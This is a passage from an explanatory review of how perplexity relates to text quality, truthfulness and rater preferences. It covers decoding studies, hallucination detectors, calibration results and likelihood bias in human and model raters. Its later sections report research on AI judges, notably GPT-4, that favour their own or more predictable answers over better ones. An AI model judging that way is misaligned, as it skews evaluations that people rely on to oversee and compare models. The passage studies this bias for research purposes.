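Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people don't write the most probable text because they avoid stating the obvious. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, turned a similar idea into a testable hypothesis. They measure the information in a text as its negative log-probability, so a predictable text carries little information and a surprising one carries a lot. The average over all the texts a source produces is the source's entropy, H. Their hypothesis is that text seems human when its information is close to the entropy of human language:

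H − ε ≤ −log p(text) ≤ H + ε

Here ε is some small margin. Text below this range is likely to seem dull, and text above it hard to follow.

The most probable outcome can be an unusual one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable run of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip, but hardly anyone would expect to see that run.

| | All heads | 60 heads and 40 tails |
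| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of one particular run | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Information per flip | 0.74 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Number of such runs | 1 | about 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Probability of getting any such run | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | about 8% |

The all-heads run is about 11 million times as probable as any particular run with 60 heads. But there are so many mixed runs that nearly every actual run is one of them and carries about 0.97 bits per flip, the coin's entropy. Similarly, human passages in the GPT-2 experiment carried about 3.6 bits per token and greedy ones about 0.6, so the greedy passages resemble a long run of heads.

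The coin example shows that the most probable outcome can be very unusual, but not that it is bad, since people have no reason to dislike a run of heads. For text, the explanation also depends on the claim that readers dislike an unusual amount of information.

To test that claim, Meister and colleagues used GPT-2 to write stories and a second model to write news summaries, with methods ranging from beam search to plain random sampling. Each method produced 200 texts per task, and five people rated each text. For every story prompt or article, the researchers estimated the model's entropy from 100 random samples, then checked which texts had an information content within one standard deviation of that estimate.

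The best texts, meaning the human original and the three highest-rated model texts for each prompt, fell within this range more often than random samples did, a difference that was statistically significant at the 1% level. Texts inside the range also had higher average ratings than those outside it.

This is decent evidence that overly predictable text is worse, but weak evidence about overly unpredictable text. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts carried too much information, because most of the generation methods favour probable tokens. The ratings of the human originals also support the hypothesis somewhat. Raters ranked them first 47% of the time, and their information content should be close to average under a model trained on similar human text.

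A more demanding test is to generate text according to the theory and see whether readers like it more. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022), by the same four researchers, tried this. At each step, their method draws from the tokens whose information is closest to the average for that step. This usually means the most probable token when the next word is nearly certain, but the method can exclude that token when many words would fit.

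The new method reduced repetition, but the stories were hardly better. They scored 4.13 and 4.15 at two settings, compared with 4.09 to 4.13 for the other methods and 4.12 for human stories. The standard errors were about 0.02, so these differences are too small to mean much. By one of the paper's two measures, the perplexity of the model's stories ranged from about 7 to 26, yet ratings barely changed. This suggests that the curve has a broad, flat top, where choosing the text with the lower perplexity would not have improved quality.

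### Noise in the training data

Yoshida and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that even a perfectly trained model can give the highest probability to terrible text if its training data contains a little noise of the wrong kind.

Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead, such as an empty text or a copy of the input. Each good translation has a probability of (1 − ε)/20, and each bad output has a probability of ε/10. A bad output becomes the most probable output only if ε exceeds 1/3, which would require very noisy data.

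Suppose the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and that there are 2¹⁰⁰ good versions. Each has a tiny probability, so the mode is a bad output unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion were bad, the mode would be bad, but a random sample from the same model would still be good all but one time in a trillion.

The mode, or most probable output, is worse for long and open-ended tasks because each good answer gets less probability as the number of good answers grows, while the bad outputs stay few. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation fell for longer sentences, but much more slowly than the probability of any single good translation. They also used exact search to find the modes of LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, for 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of them, and most of the exceptions were factual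 questions with a single answer.

If a few bad outputs outrank the good ones, a search that excludes them should find good text. For the headline about Thailand, the search returned the good translation quoted above when the output had to be exactly 12 tokens long. The most probable translations and story endings of a fixed length were almost always fluent, provided the length allowed a complete sentence. But these searches covered only 12 tokens or fewer, so they can't show what happens in long text, where loops can develop.

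For longer answers, Yoshida and colleagues used beam search with a classifier that steered LLaMA-7B away from bad outputs. Human raters preferred the steered answers 55.0% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5%, and the rest were ties. But the classifier was trained on a reward model's scores, so it was probably selecting for general quality as well as excluding empty or repetitive text. The experiment shows that some probable answers are good, but the search used the classifier's score as well as probability to find them.

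The noise account and the typical-text account are compatible. Noise explains empty outputs and copied prompts especially well. The typical-text account seems to better explain long passages that are fluent but dull, which would be a problem even if every training example were clean.

### Where greedy decoding works better

With other kinds of noise, the most probable text is better than a random sample. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A random sample would contain about 10 errors, and only about one sample in 38,000 would contain none. The most probable story would have no errors, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice at every word. The same should hold for tasks with few right answers and many different wrong ones that split the remaining probability.

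This helps explain the results of *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared the scores of aligned models from around 2024 under greedy decoding with their average scores over repeated random samples. Greedy decoding scored higher on most tests. Each table cell gives the greedy score, then the average sampled score.

| Test | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
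| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| Technical requests (Arena-Hard) | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |

The exception was AlpacaEval 2, a set of fairly simple, open-ended requests, where sampling did slightly better for most models. The gaps were largest in programming, where one odd token can break a program.

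Repetition can also be useful in closed tasks. Song and colleagues varied a setting that raises or lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. On school mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did best when the setting made repetition slightly more likely, probably because a solution has to repeat numbers from the question.

These results are consistent with the likelihood trap. Greedy decoding usually doesn't find the most probable complete answer, and the sampling in this comparison used a temperature of 1 with no limit on unlikely tokens, a method that also did badly with GPT-2. The comparison shows that avoiding improbable tokens helps in closed tasks, but not that the most probable complete answer would be the best one.

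### Recent aligned models

Aligned models show the effect much less when they write, but repetitive or useless text can still get a very good perplexity score. Even early instruction training made the most probable output empty far less often. Yoshida and colleagues tested Alpaca and Guanaco, two models made by training LLaMA to follow instructions. Their most probable outputs were empty for 16% and 7.7% of the prompts, compared with 70.7% for LLaMA. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) reports that the remaining empty outputs were mostly on prompts with many possible answers. Alpaca's most probable output was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

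The 2024 models' scores with greedy decoding in the table above also suggest that these models seldom get stuck in loops on such tasks, since a model that looped as often as GPT-2 could not solve over 80% of the mathematics problems.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) studied ways of pushing a model towards a topic or away from toxic language, including prompts, further training and direct changes to the model's internal activity. They applied these methods to three Qwen3 models and SmolLM3, each in a base and an instruction-trained version. They measured the outputs' perplexity with a separate model, OLMo2-13B, and used a larger version of OLMo2 to rate their fluency.

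Across 48 combinations of model and method, the correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. The share of different words in a text, a much simpler measure, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Examples on the topic of carrots show why perplexity failed:

| Text | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| A passage that says "carrots are carrot" over and over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots as a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
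| The opening of a story about a young rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The repetitive text had the lowest perplexity of the paper's five examples. However, most of the repetition in the study came from base models whose internal activity the researchers had altered. The same changes had little effect on the instruction-trained versions, which is largely why they stayed fluent. The study is therefore better evidence about perplexity as a score than about how aligned models normally write.

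An aligned model can also give good scores to its own useless responses, such as those without an answer in Kang and colleagues' experiment. Even among its normal responses, probability and quality can trade off, because training on human preferences changes both.

The single most probable output of a current large model is harder to determine. Greedy decoding doesn't reveal it, and Yoshida and colleagues ran exact searches only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

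## Whether probable answers are true

Perplexity could help people find true answers in two ways. A program could compare several answers to one prompt and keep the most probable, as likelihood selection does. This works only if true answers are usually more probable than false answers to the same question. A program could also score one answer to each of many prompts and flag the improbable answers for checking. Researchers call this hallucination detection. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported.

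A score can be good at detection and useless for selection. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one ten times each:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity of every answer | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Right answers | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. With perplexity as the risk score, the AUROC for these 20 answers is 90%, because most of the wrong answers come from the hard question. But perplexity can't separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question, since all ten answers to each question have the same perplexity.

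This pattern probably occurs to some extent in real data, because answers about facts that appear often in the training data tend to be both more probable and more accurate.

### Choosing between two versions of a finding

The best evidence that perplexity can be used to select true answers comes from BrainBench, which tests whether people and models can recognize real neuroscience results. Each item gives two versions of an abstract from a recent issue of *The Journal of Neuroscience*. The background and method are the same in both, but one version reports the original finding and the other a subtly altered one. Human experts choose a version and rate their confidence and expertise.

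In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the researchers give a language model the test by computing the perplexity of both versions. They count the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and the difference between the two perplexities as its confidence. In the paper's example, the perplexities are 1.459 and 2.173, so the model's choice is the first version, with a confidence of 0.714.

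In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), language models were more accurate than the experts, and a model further trained on neuroscience papers did better still. The models were also right more often when they were more confident. Perplexity was therefore useful both for choosing between versions and for judging which choices to trust.

Even small models can do this. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-2 models with under a billion parameters, trained on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, matched or exceeded the experts. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, models trained on reversed text also did very well. Luo and colleagues prove that an ideal model would give a text the same perplexity forwards and backwards, because the text's total probability is the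 same whatever order its parts are predicted in. Their own forward and backward models came close, with a correlation of 0.995 between their perplexities.

These results suggest that the models have learned which findings usually go with which methods and brain regions, and don't need to follow an argument from start to finish. If so, perplexity measures how well a finding fits earlier findings. That is useful when most new results resemble old ones, but would be misleading when a true result contradicts the literature.

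BrainBench is also an easier comparison than best-of-n selection. The two versions it compares share nearly all their words, so differences in length, style and topic mostly cancel out. Sampled answers can differ in all three, and every wrong one was probable enough for the model to write it. This may be one reason perplexity did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones in Kang and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

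### Detecting hallucinations with semantic entropy

As a detector, perplexity can wrongly flag a correct answer that has many wordings, because each wording gets only part of the probability. Semantic entropy avoids this by measuring how much a model's answers differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a simple version:

1. Draw K answers to the same question at random.
2. Use a second model to check, for each pair of answers, whether each one implies the other.
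3. Put answers that imply each other into the same group.
4. Take each group's share of the answers as its probability, pₖ.
5. Compute the entropy of the groups: H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times. Six answers give Canberra in four different wordings, three give Sydney in two wordings, and one gives Melbourne. Grouped by city, the answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.90. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of about 1.89 and make the model seem much less certain than it is. If all ten answers gave the same city, the semantic entropy would be zero.

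Semantic entropy is measured for a question as a whole, so it can indicate that a model is unreliable on that question but can't rank the answers. Benchmarks that compare it with perplexity therefore test only how well each measure detects unreliability, with one scored answer per question.

Benchmark results differ on whether perplexity or semantic entropy better separates true answers from false ones. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four Llama and Qwen models, and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers. Perplexity had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and type of task. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that semantic entropy did better. They compared it with the average negative log-probability per token,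 which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. On trivia questions, averaged over four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 83% and the log-probability score had 65%. Semantic entropy also did better on two sets of biomedical questions.

Both teams tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and still got opposite results:

| AUROC on TriviaQA | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
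| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Phillips and colleagues | 66.4% | 88.4% |

Phillips and colleagues computed semantic entropy by drawing ten answers per question and counting the answers in each group, while Li and colleagues drew five and weighted each answer by its probability. Weighting can hide disagreement. If two contradictory answers have log-probabilities of −2 and −6, counting gives each half the weight, and the semantic entropy is 0.69. Weighting by probability gives the more probable answer 98% of the weight, which lowers the semantic entropy to 0.09.

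But this can't explain why perplexity itself did so much better on one benchmark than on the other. The prompts, the method of generating answers or the grading must matter too. An AUROC from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well perplexity will work elsewhere.

The AUROC for perplexity also varies with the type of task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues report 83% on calls to software tools, 76% on question answering and 64% on summaries. For the other three models, it was between 54% and 58% on summaries, barely better than guessing.

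Both scores fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. Phillips and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B had a semantic entropy near zero on many trivia questions, including many it got wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*) had two models answer 100 trivia questions and then answer each one three more times. All three new answers agreed with the original for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The counts are small, but they suggest that consistent errors are not rare.

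Such errors are a serious problem for a system that should answer only when it is reliable. When Phillips and colleagues tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, they could not use either score to get the error rate among answered questions down to 15% unless the model declined to answer nearly every question.

### When misconceptions are probable

Errors that many people share are an especially hard case, because a model may have learned them as thoroughly as any fact. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans created the TruthfulQA test to measure how much models imitate such falsehoods. Li and colleagues ran their detectors on TruthfulQA and on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. Each cell below gives the AUROC on TriviaQA, then on TruthfulQA.

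| Model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Trained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.1 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 54.4 | 82.7 / 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0 / 61.6 | 70.9 / 55.1 | 91.7 / 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 / 63.2 | 71.5 / 58.5 | 85.4 / 85.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0 / 68.9 | 71.4 / 60.2 | 86.6 / 75.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.8 / 65.8 | 70.2 / 56.7 | 87.1 / 81.1 |

Perplexity was a worse detector on TruthfulQA for every model, including the 70-billion-parameter one. Low perplexity is thus much weaker evidence of truth when a question invites a popular misconception. The figures near 50% may overstate perplexity's performance, because the benchmark's AUROCs all seem to be 50% or higher, although very weak detectors should sometimes fall below that by chance.

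The classifier in the last column did much better. It uses the model's internal activity and was trained on answers labeled right or wrong. The internal activity may contain information about truth that the output probabilities lack. But Li and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on questions from the same dataset, so it may instead have learned which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong.

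### What calibration can show

In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are right. This makes confidence useful evidence of truth, but only on average. A model can be calibrated overall and still be badly overconfident on one subject if it is underconfident on others.

A calibrated model can also produce many false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, build on a theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which gives a rough lower limit:

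hallucination rate ≳ share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data − miscalibration

The share of facts that occur exactly once in the data is an estimate of the total probability of facts that never occur in it. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to statements that are not in the data, without being able to separate the true ones from the false ones. If 20% of the facts occur once and the miscalibration is 5 percentage points, at least about 15% of the facts the model generates will be false.

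Ramesh and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny model that generates combinations of a person, a food and a place. Of the 25,000 possible combinations, 2,000 counted as true, and the model trained on 200 examples of them. When they duplicated some of those examples, the model became overconfident in them. This worse calibration led it to produce somewhat fewer false combinations, though the improvement was uneven.

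People can also ask a model to state its confidence, but the results vary widely. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence had an AUROC of 96% for one model and 94% for the other, compared with 77% and 79% for agreement among samples. In the larger benchmark by Li and colleagues, stated confidence was usually a worse detector than perplexity. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

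Training a model to predict its own accuracy improves its predictions, but what it learns depends on the subject. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. Without this training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After it, a confidence score read from their internal activity had a correlation of 0.73 on categories of question left out of the training.

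The researchers then checked what the trained confidence was measuring. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the right option. They defined its consistency as how far it concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

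For Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence had these correlations with the two measures:

| Subject of training and test | With accuracy | With consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, while the medical ones came from different branches of medicine. The model was confident on many medical questions that it consistently got wrong. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although it scored lower than that on many questions.

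The other models showed broadly the same pattern. Models trained on arithmetic could predict their accuracy on arithmetic, but on science and medicine their confidence followed consistency more closely. Consistency was also easier to learn and appeared earlier in training. Yax and colleagues argue that a model has no direct access to the truth, so a false belief and a true one can produce the same internal signal.

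This finding supports the doubt about the classifier's good results on TruthfulQA, since the classifier had also trained on similar questions. The finding applies most clearly to recall, because the models answered without written reasoning. The models were also fairly small, so current large models may be better at predicting whether their own answers are correct.

### Choosing the more accurate model

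Perplexity can also mislead people comparing models. Ramesh and colleagues studied differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single piece of training data has much influence on the model. They trained copies of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without this protection. Each copy then wrote articles from titles alone.

The researchers measured accuracy with FactScore. A language model splits an article into short claims and checks each one against a source, in this case the real Wikipedia article. The FactScore is the percentage of claims the source supports, so an article with 12 supported claims out of 20 scores 60%.

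Across 231 science topics, the private model often had the lower average perplexity. But its average FactScore was 53.6%, compared with 56.1% for the ordinary model, a small but statistically significant difference. FactScore is imperfect, and its ratings often differed from those of human annotators. But the annotators, who rated articles about AI, also found more unsupported claims in the private model's output.

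Ramesh and colleagues conclude that perplexity is not a proxy for hallucinations. Their comparison is good evidence that a model with lower perplexity can be less accurate than one with higher perplexity. It is weaker evidence about articles written by the same model, where perplexity and accuracy could still be related.

Veličković and colleagues give a formula for the log-perplexity of a model that answers yes-or-no questions with constant confidence. If the model is right a share a of the time and gives its chosen answer a probability c, then:

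log-perplexity = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

The first part is the penalty from questions that the model gets right, and the second is the penalty from those it gets wrong. Here are two such models:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Penalty from right answers | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Penalty from wrong answers | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.93 | 0.61 |

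Model B has the better score. A would have to be right about 87% of the time to match it at a confidence of 0.99. If A lowered its confidence to 0.80, in line with its accuracy, its log-perplexity would be 0.50 and it would beat B. In this simple setting, perplexity ranks two models correctly if both are well calibrated.

Lower confidence may also partly explain the private models' perplexity. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training made a model spread its probability over more tokens.

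The formula is for choosing between models, based on how much probability each one gives to the answers in an answer key. Likelihood selection has no answer key. It chooses among one model's answers by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to them.

### The copying theorem

The theorem by Veličković and colleagues about copying strings of bits also concerns the evaluation of models. It applies to Transformers that write from left to right and represent the position of each token in one of the common ways. It assumes greedy decoding and a lower limit on the probability of any token. It also assumes that there is some endless string of bits that the model can copy correctly up to any length, always giving the right next bit a probability above one half by a fixed margin. The proof has three steps:

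1. By an earlier theorem, such a model gives almost the same output probabilities for two inputs of equal length that end in the same symbol, provided they differ in a small enough fraction of positions.
2. Take a very long string that the model copies correctly, and flip one bit. The output probabilities barely change, so the model writes the original string again, which is now the wrong answer.
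3. Compute the perplexity of the correct copy of the changed string. Only the flipped bit is improbable. The lower limit on probabilities caps the penalty for that bit, and dividing by the length of the string makes it negligible.

The perplexity in the last step is that of the correct copy, but the model writes a wrong one. Someone who saw only the perplexities would conclude that the model could copy both strings. The theorem does not compare samples, but its reasoning also counts against likelihood selection. If the flipped bit is the last one, the wrong copy is more probable than the correct one, so likelihood selection would rank it higher.

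Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, by asking it to copy a run of zeros and the same run with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the model still gave the zeros high probability at most lengths. The two perplexities moved closer together, as the theorem predicts. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes tended to start a new line or end its reply too early.

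They also studied how often choosing a model by perplexity gives the wrong one in practice. They trained a small Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of those lengths, copies with lower perplexity were almost always more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and accuracy. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy on these strings had one of the worst perplexities.

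## Why readers and model judges rate fluent text highly

Researchers can check a trivia answer against an answer key, but they usually measure helpfulness by asking people or other models to rate answers. If the raters like predictable text, they will give low-perplexity answers higher ratings even when those answers are no more useful. Ratings are therefore good evidence that perplexity tracks helpfulness only if raters give fluency little credit beyond its value to the reader.

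### Ease of reading and judged truth

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily a person takes in information. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed that it can affect what people believe. They presented statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background, and asked people whether each statement was true. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the hard-to-read ones. The colour of a statement gave no evidence of whether it was true, so ease of reading alone seems to have made the statements more believable.

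Familiar wording can also make text easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) list other psychological findings that suggest people favor familiar text. People tend to like things they have met before, treat what comes easily to mind as more likely, and examine information less critically when it fits their expectations. Stock phrases and familiar templates benefit from all three tendencies, and language models also assign them high probability. But text that a model rates as probable is not always easy to read, and the recited word lists that scored so well under GPT-2 would be very hard for a person to read.

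The style of an answer can also make people trust false information. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers attribute this to a conversational manner weakening people's belief that machines lack human intuition. Tools for verifying the answers made users more sceptical. The study is good evidence that style can raise trust regardless of accuracy, but it concerns conversational style rather than fluency, and a dry encyclopaedia entry can be as fluent as a friendly chat.

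### Typicality bias in preference data

Developers collect large sets of human ratings to train reward models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that the people who supply these ratings favour text that is typical of what a base model would write, and call this typicality bias. They model the rating of an answer y to a prompt x as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log p_base(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, p_base is its probability under a base model, and ε is noise. The number α measures the bias. If it is positive, raters tend to prefer the more probable of two equally useful answers.

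To estimate α, the researchers needed pairs of answers that were about equally good. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. The method had three steps:

1. Find pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. There were 6,874.
2. Compute each answer's average log-probability per token, ℓ, under a large base model. The researchers did this with both Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.
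3. Find the value of α that best predicts which answer in each pair got the higher helpfulness rating.

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn a difference in scores into a chance of winning:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)))

The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Suppose two equally correct answers have perplexities of 3 and 6. Their average log-probabilities differ by log 2, or 0.69, so under the formula the more predictable answer has about a 60% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were lower, at 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

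In four other preference datasets, tested with five smaller base models, the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. These datasets mostly lack separate ratings for correctness, so some of the preferred answers may have been more probable because they were right. One of the datasets contains ratings by GPT-4 instead of people. Even at face value, the figures mean that a program choosing the more probable of two answers would disagree with the raters in at least 38% of cases.

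The HelpSteer result is stronger, but it doesn't prove that raters are making a mistake. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness and relevance, and the more probable one may be better in these respects. The answers were also matched on people's ratings of correctness. If fluent text seems more true, as the psychology suggests, a fluent answer may be less accurate than an awkward one with the same rating.

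### Likelihood bias in model judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge instead. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether such judges overrate probable text. They put the judge's and human ratings of each text on the same scale and subtracted the human rating from the judge's. They then computed the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log-probability. A correlation of zero means no likelihood bias, and 1 means that the more probable a text is, the more the judge overrates it compared with people.

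The judges were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, both now old. One task was to rate English sentences written from structured data, such as a table of facts about a person. The bias depended on what the judge was rating:

| Criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance to the data | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Coverage of the data | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.17 |
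| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |

GPT-3.5's likelihood bias was weakest when it scored fluency, probably because people also tend to find probable sentences more fluent, so its scores won't differ much from theirs. Probability should matter less for coverage, which depends on whether a sentence includes all the data. Yet a biased judge might give a complete but oddly worded sentence 3 out of 5 for coverage and a smoother one 5. The bias is therefore largest on some of the criteria where people most need a check that goes beyond fluency.

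Ohi and colleagues use total log-probability, which is lower for longer texts, so part of the measured bias could be a bias against longer texts. But reducing the measured bias also brought the judges' ratings closer to human ratings. When the prompt included eight examples on which the judge had been especially biased, along with their human ratings, GPT-3.5's overall bias on this task fell from 0.38 to 0.32 and Llama's from 0.17 to 0.02. The correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The baseline prompt contained eight random examples, so the gain did not come simply from adding examples.

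*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) similarly found that the summaries GPT-4 gave top marks had lower average perplexity than those experts gave top marks, while the summaries it rated low had higher average perplexity than those experts rated low. Model judges also gave lower ratings to summaries of less predictable source documents, but the experts' ratings showed no such correlation.

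### When a judge seems to prefer its own writing

A model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model. A model judge that rates predictable text higher will therefore often choose its own answers, even if it cannot identify their author. Suppose a judge picks the text with the lower perplexity 80% of the time, whoever the author is. If its own answer has the lower perplexity in 90% of pairs, it will pick its own answer in 74% of pairs.

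In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested whether model judges favor their own answers, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people compared answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested, and some weaker judges slightly underrated their own answers.

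In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The human rater preferred the direct answer and GPT-4 preferred its own. A disagreement like this is more about style than quality. Some of the measured bias may come from noise in the human ratings. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs that included one, so the remaining 12% probably contained many pairs where the two answers were about equally good.

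To test whether perplexity explains judges' bias towards their own answers, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity under the judge. As the difference grew, most judges' preference for the more predictable answer increased more than people's did. For a given difference, most judges were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own, which supports the idea that they were responding to predictability instead of authorship. The explanation is untested for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because its probabilities weren't available. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable answers more than people did.

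Newer results suggest that perplexity only partly explains self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined judges that check outputs against a list of criteria, using a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours its own outputs. If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio would be close to 1 among outputs with similar perplexity. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.03 on a set of health questions but 1.48 on a set of programming problems. The ratio on the programming problems was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own when asked, and lower for the rest. Judges may therefore also favour outputs because they recognize them as their own, although outputs in the same quarter can still differ in perplexity.

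*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges that compare answers in different languages. The correlation between the difference in log-perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

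A judge may also choose its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting reliable reference judgements from the judge's scores. For example, if a judge picks its own answers in 70% of comparisons and the reference judgements favour them in 65%, the bias is 5 percentage points. In the paper's tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models tended to have less self-preference.

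### Does training make judges prefer predictable text?

Training on instructions and preferences makes a model's own writing more predictable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked whether this training also makes the model prefer predictable writing when judging. For two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, they had the versions saved after each training stage write very short stories and judge them.

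Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family, which removed self-preference from the test. A base model can't reliably follow an instruction to grade, so the researchers gave every judge an unfinished sentence saying that the better response was response A or B, and read off the probabilities of the two letters. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Then they fitted a simple formula:

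p = a + b × (difference in log-perplexity) + c × (difference in log length)

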